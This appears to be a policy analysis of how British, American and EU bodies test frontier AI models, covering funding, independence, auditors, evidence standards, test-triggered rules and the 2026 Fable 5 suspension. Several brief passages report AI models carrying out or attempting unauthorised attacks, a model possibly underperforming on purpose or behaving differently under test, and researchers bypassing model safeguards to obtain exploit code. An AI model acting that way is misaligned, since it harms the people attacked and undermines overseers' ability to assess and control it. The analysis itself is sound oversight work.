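The AI Security Institute (AISI) responds to this problem in its plan of 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development itself. It proposes to work out new practices with developers, other governments and technical bodies such as CAISSI. These could later inform formal technical standards. Involving developers is sensible because they know most about the work the rules would cover. But the practices are voluntary, and AISI might not find out if a company ignored one.

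According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice already require developers to plan for the risks of using models internally and to carry out those plans. Under SB 53, developers must also send the state summaries of their own assessments. In each case, officials receive the company's account of the model without getting access to the model itself. The EU's AI Act excludes models that developers use only for research and development before putting them on the market, so the AI Office may have no right to test a model that never goes on sale.

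In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government and the public to know more about how far companies have automated their research. They chose measures that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small. Regular figures on automation would meet that condition and show officials when to look more closely, but someone would still have to check the figures.

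### Staff and money

AISI's technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to a progress report listed by AISI, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. That year AISI advertised salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, while the leading companies advertised basic salaries of more than $300,000 for research engineers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has recruited well despite the lower pay. Early access to the newest models is probably part of the attraction, and if so, losing it would also make staff harder to keep.

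Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, describes AISI as the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. It puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and says the government gave the agency £240 million in 2025. If each specialist cost $300,000 in pay and overheads, CAISSI's $10 million a year would cover 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the government had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has also run the centre since then (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press, republished in La Nación).

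The EU's AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only one of its units works on safety. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with evaluating risks such as cyber offence and loss of control. The body with the strongest legal powers therefore has to buy some of the expertise it needs to use them.

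Britain's November Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street. This came on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. HM Treasury had published a wider AI package on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Budget Bytes*, from the industry association techUK, lists the security items.

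| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100m for a laboratory | £165m |
| AISI | £120m |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m |
| **Total** | **£415m** |

If this is the same money, the list leaves about £85 million of the £500 million unexplained. Some of that may be for schools, hospitals and councils, which are not listed separately. AISI would receive £120 million, which is less than a quarter of the total and would last less than two years at its present rate of spending. The two cyber items pay mainly for defences that are useful against any attacker but do not help anyone judge whether a model is safe. Describing the whole £500 million as money for testing AI would therefore overstate the amount several times over.

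AISI also needs a secure environment for its tests. After its agents acted against real people in July, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to tighten controls on internet access and add live monitoring, and could resume most evaluations only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For part of September, AISI could not run its most dangerous tests even on models it already had.

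### Who the testers answer to

The American centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its first tasks came from Biden's executive order. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In 2026 it became CAISSI, after Trump began to prefer the term "super intelligence". The centre kept testing for dangerous abilities through these changes. But it now has to defend American companies abroad as well as find faults in their products, and publishing a fault could help a foreign regulator justify regulating them.

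The Associated Press also reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. In October The Information had reported that three senior officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Cairncross's office asked companies to withhold their models from AISI.

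Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The second view has some merit, because a small unit deep in the Commerce Department can easily be overlooked, and a White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with that department. Neither report shows that anyone changed a finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have no way to notice a change, and in August members of Congress began to ask why it had stopped.

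The AI Security Institute (AISI) is not independent of ministers either. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can redirect its work, as they did in 2025 when they dropped bias from its remit. It also has research partnerships with companies whose models it tests, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The new biosecurity laboratory will have a similar problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That is up to twice what the government is paying for the laboratory. Much of it is credits for using the companies' models, which cost the companies less than list price to provide. Even so, the laboratory could find it hard to criticise two companies it depends on so heavily.

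Some evidence suggests that dependence has not silenced AISI. On 28 September, while the White House request was still in force, it published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on real people. However, outsiders cannot know how many findings an institute chose to leave out. AISI could reduce that doubt by agreeing with each company, before testing begins, which results it will publish and when.

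The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also wants to build up Europe's AI industry, so a commissioner could discourage a politically inconvenient investigation. The Office could still continue an investigation if the company stopped cooperating.

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, backed by pressure from the White House | Legal right, mainly for models on the market |
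| Resources | About £66m a year, with £120m more announced | $10m a year | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work |
| Who it answers to | The technology department | The Commerce Department and, informally, a White House office | The European Commission |
| What can follow a bad result | It can warn the developer and ministers, and publish | The White House can press the company to restrict a release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company |

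### What happened at Boeing

Legal power does not guarantee a proper check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft, could demand any document from Boeing and refuse to certify an aircraft, but it still approved the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

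The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing. Under a long-standing system, some Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf while the company paid them. In September 2020, after an investigation, the House of Representatives' transport committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, a delay the company recognised could be catastrophic. Several of the employees representing the FAA knew about the result but did not report it to the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft did not know about the change. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

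The FAA had reasons to delegate. Flying had become extremely safe under the same system, and the agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Any government that tries to check every frontier model will be similarly short of staff, so some delegation is likely. Boeing's case suggests that the regulator must at least decide which questions to answer itself, and must learn about product changes without relying on people whose careers depend on the manufacturer. Congress moved in that direction in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf.

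Delegation would be riskier with AI in one respect, because testing standards are less developed. The FAA could compare Boeing's work with detailed standards that engineers had developed over decades. But Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent made the right booking can miss a serious mistake along the way.

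### Auditors, evaluators and committees

Because governments lack the staff to do all the checking, companies and legislators have proposed other people to do it. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to set up internal teams to control risks, hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and create a board committee by 31 January 2027. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, and its committee decides what to do about a bad report. According to the Associated Press, the administration has not said how it will monitor any of this. A conscientious company could learn a lot from such an audit, but the public might never know if a careless company chose an undemanding auditor.

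State legislators want firmer checks. The Illinois measure that OpenAI endorsed makes outside audits compulsory, so a company could not cancel them if they became inconvenient. California's SB 813 addresses companies' freedom to pick any assessor they like by creating a process for approving independent organisations. Each measure depends on the other, because an audit does little good if the auditor is incompetent, and an approved auditor can do nothing until someone hires it. An audit requirement also does not by itself allow the state to stop a model that does badly.

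Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a British version, in which AISI would help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that meet them. Several national institutes already use AISI's testing software, so new firms could start with that. Certification would show that a firm is competent, but a developer could still drop a certified firm for reporting unfavourable results.

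Embedded evaluators reverse the Boeing arrangement, because they work inside the company but for another employer. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The evaluators could see internal models, failed tests and changes of plan that an annual auditor would probably miss. But the companies decide what access to give them, and neither has fully kept its promise yet, according to Mowshowitz. The evaluators also cannot order a company to stop.

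METR's November study of Anthropic shows how much inside access can reveal, but also that the company controls what happens to the evidence. METR could publish its conclusion despite Anthropic's redactions, so readers have an outside group's judgement and not just the company's word. But they cannot check the reasoning behind that judgement, and no regulator had the power to act on the result.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees what | Who can act on a bad result |
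|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Auditors see what the company shows them | The company, through its own committee |
| Illinois and California measures | Most likely the developer | Auditors or approved assessors see the developer's work; the state depends largely on their findings | The developer; the state, if the developer breaks the law |
| Embedded evaluators | The company or the evaluators' own funders | Evaluators see internal work, within limits the company sets | The company |
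| METR's study | Anthropic commissioned it | METR saw the evidence; the public saw a redacted version | Anthropic |

Experimental evidence indicates that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year trial with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories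 then polluted less.

A government could copy most of this for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. The repeat measurements would be harder to arrange. In Gujarat the second team could go back to the same chimney, but a second team at an AI company would need access to the same model and internal records. In METR's case, Anthropic would have to let a government institute read the redacted evidence in confidence.

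## How much evidence should a government need before it acts?

A government would get better evidence about AI from auditors it assigns and pays. But setting up such a system takes years, and companies will release many new models in the meantime, so ministers have to decide what to do with the evidence they already have. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may lock in a measure that doesn't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

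### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" rules. They also wanted research on marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to a danger beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing regulation until someone understood AI's marginal risk.

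*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government which demands too much evidence may never get it, because companies choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. There is also no data on a kind of disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it broke up on its tenth flight in 1986. Nine safe flights are too few to rule out a failure rate of 28% with 95% confidence.

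Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco beside a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed California's SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is weak evidence of bad faith, because people can honestly say that evidence is thin when it is. By 1965 British and American health authorities had already concluded that smoking causes cancer, whereas Lofgren was writing about disasters that had not happened.

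Bommasani and colleagues can also answer that their high standard applies only to highly committal rules, so governments could still require companies to disclose information. But Casper and colleagues found the article's proposed milestones so vague that nobody could say when researchers had reached them. Anyone who wanted a delay could always claim that the evidence was not ready yet. Casper and colleagues also complain that the article did not list the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

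The two sides have since moved closer together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, argued that evidence should include predictions, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. It recommended policies that produce more evidence, such as incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside testers. Casper and colleagues had asked for much the same thing.

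This suggests a way to tell an honest demand for evidence from a delaying tactic. Someone who wants the evidence should support rules that would produce it. Newsom said in his veto message that regulation must rest on empirical evidence, and he passed this test when he later signed SB 53.

### Do early rules entrench mistakes?

People who want governments to wait also argue that a bad rule is hard to remove, because companies design their products around it and officials build careers on enforcing it. Cigarette makers designed their products around the American tar test without making smoking safer. Developers could likewise train AI models to pass an official test without making the models safer.

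But a government can also entrench a mistake by doing nothing. By the time the United States began to remove lead from petrol, cars and refineries had depended on it for decades. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about the early internet, whose first design choices shaped what governments could do later. They recommend that laws let officials change a threshold, or replace the measure behind it, as the technology changes.

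Such revisions are possible but can be slow. The EU needed a new law, the Omnibus, just to postpone its duties for high-risk AI. Entrenchment is therefore a better argument against writing a particular test into law than against a reporting duty, which a later government could drop with little disruption.

### When is it right to wait?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models makes a certain disaster possible. If they do, the disaster will happen within the next ten years, with each year equally likely, and cost £100 billion. A rule would have a 50% chance of preventing it. The rule would cost £3 billion, mostly through delayed products, no matter when the government adopted it.

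If the government acts now, the expected benefit is 10% × 50% × £100 billion, or £5 billion. Subtracting the £3 billion cost leaves £2 billion, so acting now is better than never acting.

Waiting a year could be better still. Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. Nine times out of ten, the government would learn there is no danger and save £3 billion. Otherwise it would adopt the rule a year late, and the one-in-ten chance that the disaster had already happened would reduce the rule's expected benefit from £50 billion to £45 billion. Waiting is therefore worth 10% × (£45 billion − £3 billion), or £4.2 billion, more than twice the value of acting now.

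Research is rarely that conclusive. If the study had only a 40% chance of detecting a real danger, waiting would be worth 40% of £4.2 billion, or about £1.7 billion, and the government should act now. With these numbers, waiting is the better choice only if the study has at least a 48% chance of detecting a real danger.

| What happens during the year | Chance that a real disaster strikes in that year | Value of waiting | Better choice (acting now is worth £2.0bn) |
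|---|---|---|---|
| Research settles whether the danger is real | 10% | £4.2bn | Wait |
| Research settles it, but the danger is more immediate | 60% | £1.7bn | Act now |
| Research has a 40% chance of detecting a real danger | 10% | £1.7bn | Act now |
| Research teaches nothing | 10% | £1.5bn | Act now |
| A £0.2bn disclosure rule raises the chance of detection to 80% | 10% | £3.2bn | Adopt the disclosure rule and wait on the main one |

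The last row shows why both sides of the dispute could support disclosure. A rule that imposes little burden can be worth having even if it prevents no harm by itself, because it helps the government learn more during the year it waits.

Entrenchment also affects this calculation, because a government that can repeal its rules in practice has less reason to wait. Suppose the rule's cost were spread evenly over ten years, and the government could repeal the rule if the research found no danger. Acting now would then be worth about £4.4 billion, slightly more than waiting for conclusive research.

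Small changes to the guesses can also reverse the answer. If the chance of danger is below 6%, or the rule's chance of preventing the disaster is below 30%, acting now costs more than it saves. AI experts' estimates of the danger differ by much more than the gap between 6% and 10%. Officials know even less about the rule's chance of preventing the disaster, because it depends on whether the safety measures work.

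Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful", since there are no past cases to learn from. They are right that such estimates are unreliable, but a government that refuses to make one still has to decide whether to adopt the rule. In this example, a government that cares only about expected costs and never adopts the rule is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 6%. The method also works badly for a disaster from which society could not recover, because multiplying a tiny, invented probability by an almost unlimited loss can justify nearly any rule.

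### Who has to prove what?

When the evidence is too weak for such a calculation, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the government has it, a company can sell a product until officials show that it is dangerous, but if the company has it, the company must first show that the product is safe enough. Stuart Russell wants to put "the onus on the developer", as in medicine, aviation and nuclear power, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*.

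American drug law protected many babies from thalidomide because it let the regulator delay a drug without proof that it was harmful. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960, the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, where a company could then start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more, though she had no evidence that the drug harmed unborn children. Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but relatively few in the United States, where it had reached patients only through samples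 that Richardson-Merrell gave to doctors.

In October 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug and could no longer just wait for a deadline to pass. Companies also had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. This second requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, largely because of its prices, and the thalidomide scandal helped him pass a bill he had already written.

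Once drug makers had to show that their products worked, the FDA had outside experts review about 3,400 drugs that had come onto the market since 1938, and eventually found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. AI developers likewise use safety measures that seem sensible, and some of these measures may do very little.

The law also had drawbacks. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962. In the 1980s people with AIDS protested that they were dying while the FDA waited for proof. The agency later began approving some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, on condition that the company completed further trials.

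Governments could apply several of these ideas to AI. They could stop treating an official's silence as permission, assess separately what a model can do and whether its safety measures work, and allow a limited release while a developer gathers more evidence.

Drug trials themselves would be harder to copy for AI. A drug has a stated use and stays the same after approval, while people use a frontier model for almost anything and its developer keeps changing it. Researchers can count how many patients recover, but they cannot run a trial to count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevents. Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. It may also do harm during testing, whereas a company can safely store a drug until it is approved.

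No amount of testing can rule out every failure, so a law that demanded certainty that an AI system is safe would amount to a ban. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It allows a lower standard than certainty, but someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

### Rules triggered by test results

A government can also decide in advance that if a model can do X, its developer must do Y. People who disagree about how soon models will be able to do X can still agree on this rule. Someone who thinks no model will ever do X should expect the rule to impose very little burden.

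Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already set themselves rules of this kind. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that these triggers are internal to each company. Anthropic says it may lower the protections it requires if another developer passes a threshold without them. The EU's AI Act puts a trigger into law, but bases it on the amount of computation used in training rather than on a test of what the model can do.

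A trigger based on a test has to allow for chance. Suppose a law required extra protections for any model that took over AISI's hardest simulated network in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60% would fall outside the rule about one time in six, and a model with a true rate of 40% would fall under it more than a third of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, each of these errors would happen less than 3% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt cost $168. At that price, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

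More attempts don't help if the developer makes little effort to bring out the model's ability, or if the model does badly on purpose. An outside tester should therefore run the test, and the threshold should be some way below the dangerous level. But a low threshold causes more false alarms, and Mengesha warns that these damage a rule's credibility and create pressure to relax it.

The second half of the rule is harder to write. If a law says "the developer must have effective safeguards", officials still have to judge whether the safeguards are effective. The law could instead require something they can check, such as limiting access to approved users until outside testers have tried for a set number of hours to get past the safeguards and failed.

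Mengesha also proposes a public registry of plans for emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each say in advance under what conditions they would act and what they would do. They might also have to put up money, which they would lose if they failed to act when those conditions were met. The registry would show gaps before a crisis, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut a system down.

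Dario Amodei's proposal of 30 November relies more on judgement. He suggested that a new law could let CAISSI decide when a pause is warranted, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Officials with that power could respond to a danger that nobody had foreseen when writing the rules. But companies would find the officials' decisions harder to predict, and lobbyists would have more to gain from influencing those decisions.

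### Has a test ever led a government to stop a model?

The closest known case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

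A test from outside government prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got round the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also traces the dispute to Amazon's finding.

Anthropic says that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It had an obvious interest in saying so. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts. If Anthropic is right, the bypass added almost no risk, and officials could have found this out by trying the same task on other models.

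In the government's defence, a serious bypass could have done a lot of damage while officials studied it, and they could reverse a suspension. Acting on weak evidence is easier to justify when the measure is temporary. But this suspension cut off a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use.

Government testing had a clearer role in bringing Fable 5 back. Anthropic trained a new filter against the bypass, and the testing centre, then called CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards. The controls ended on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic reports that CAISI thought both sets of safeguards were extremely strong. CAISI could not easily confirm this publicly, because administration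 officials had told it earlier that month to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

After the suspension, Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Officials could use such a scale to decide in advance which scores would trigger action, although they would be wise to get the scores from someone other than the developer.

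The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 later that June is less clear. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Officials may have been reacting to a test result, but neither they nor OpenAI have publicly identified one.

Other governments have blocked or delayed AI products for different reasons. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month over its handling of personal data. China's compulsory tests, which mostly cover the content of chatbots' answers, have probably delayed some chatbots.

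Companies have held back models after their own tests. Anthropic paused frontier releases after its filters against misuse fell short of its own standard, CyberScoop reports. OpenAI stopped rolling out GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But Amodei described Anthropic's separate six-week training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular risk, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

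Congress may give more weight to government tests. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, congressional investigators reported in November that they had bypassed the safeguards of four leading chatbots, and Senator Maggie Hassan promised an early hearing and possibly mandatory testing before release.

There is no confirmed public case of a government stopping a model because its own testers found a dangerous ability. In the United States, outsiders might not know if this had happened. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite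 an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them.
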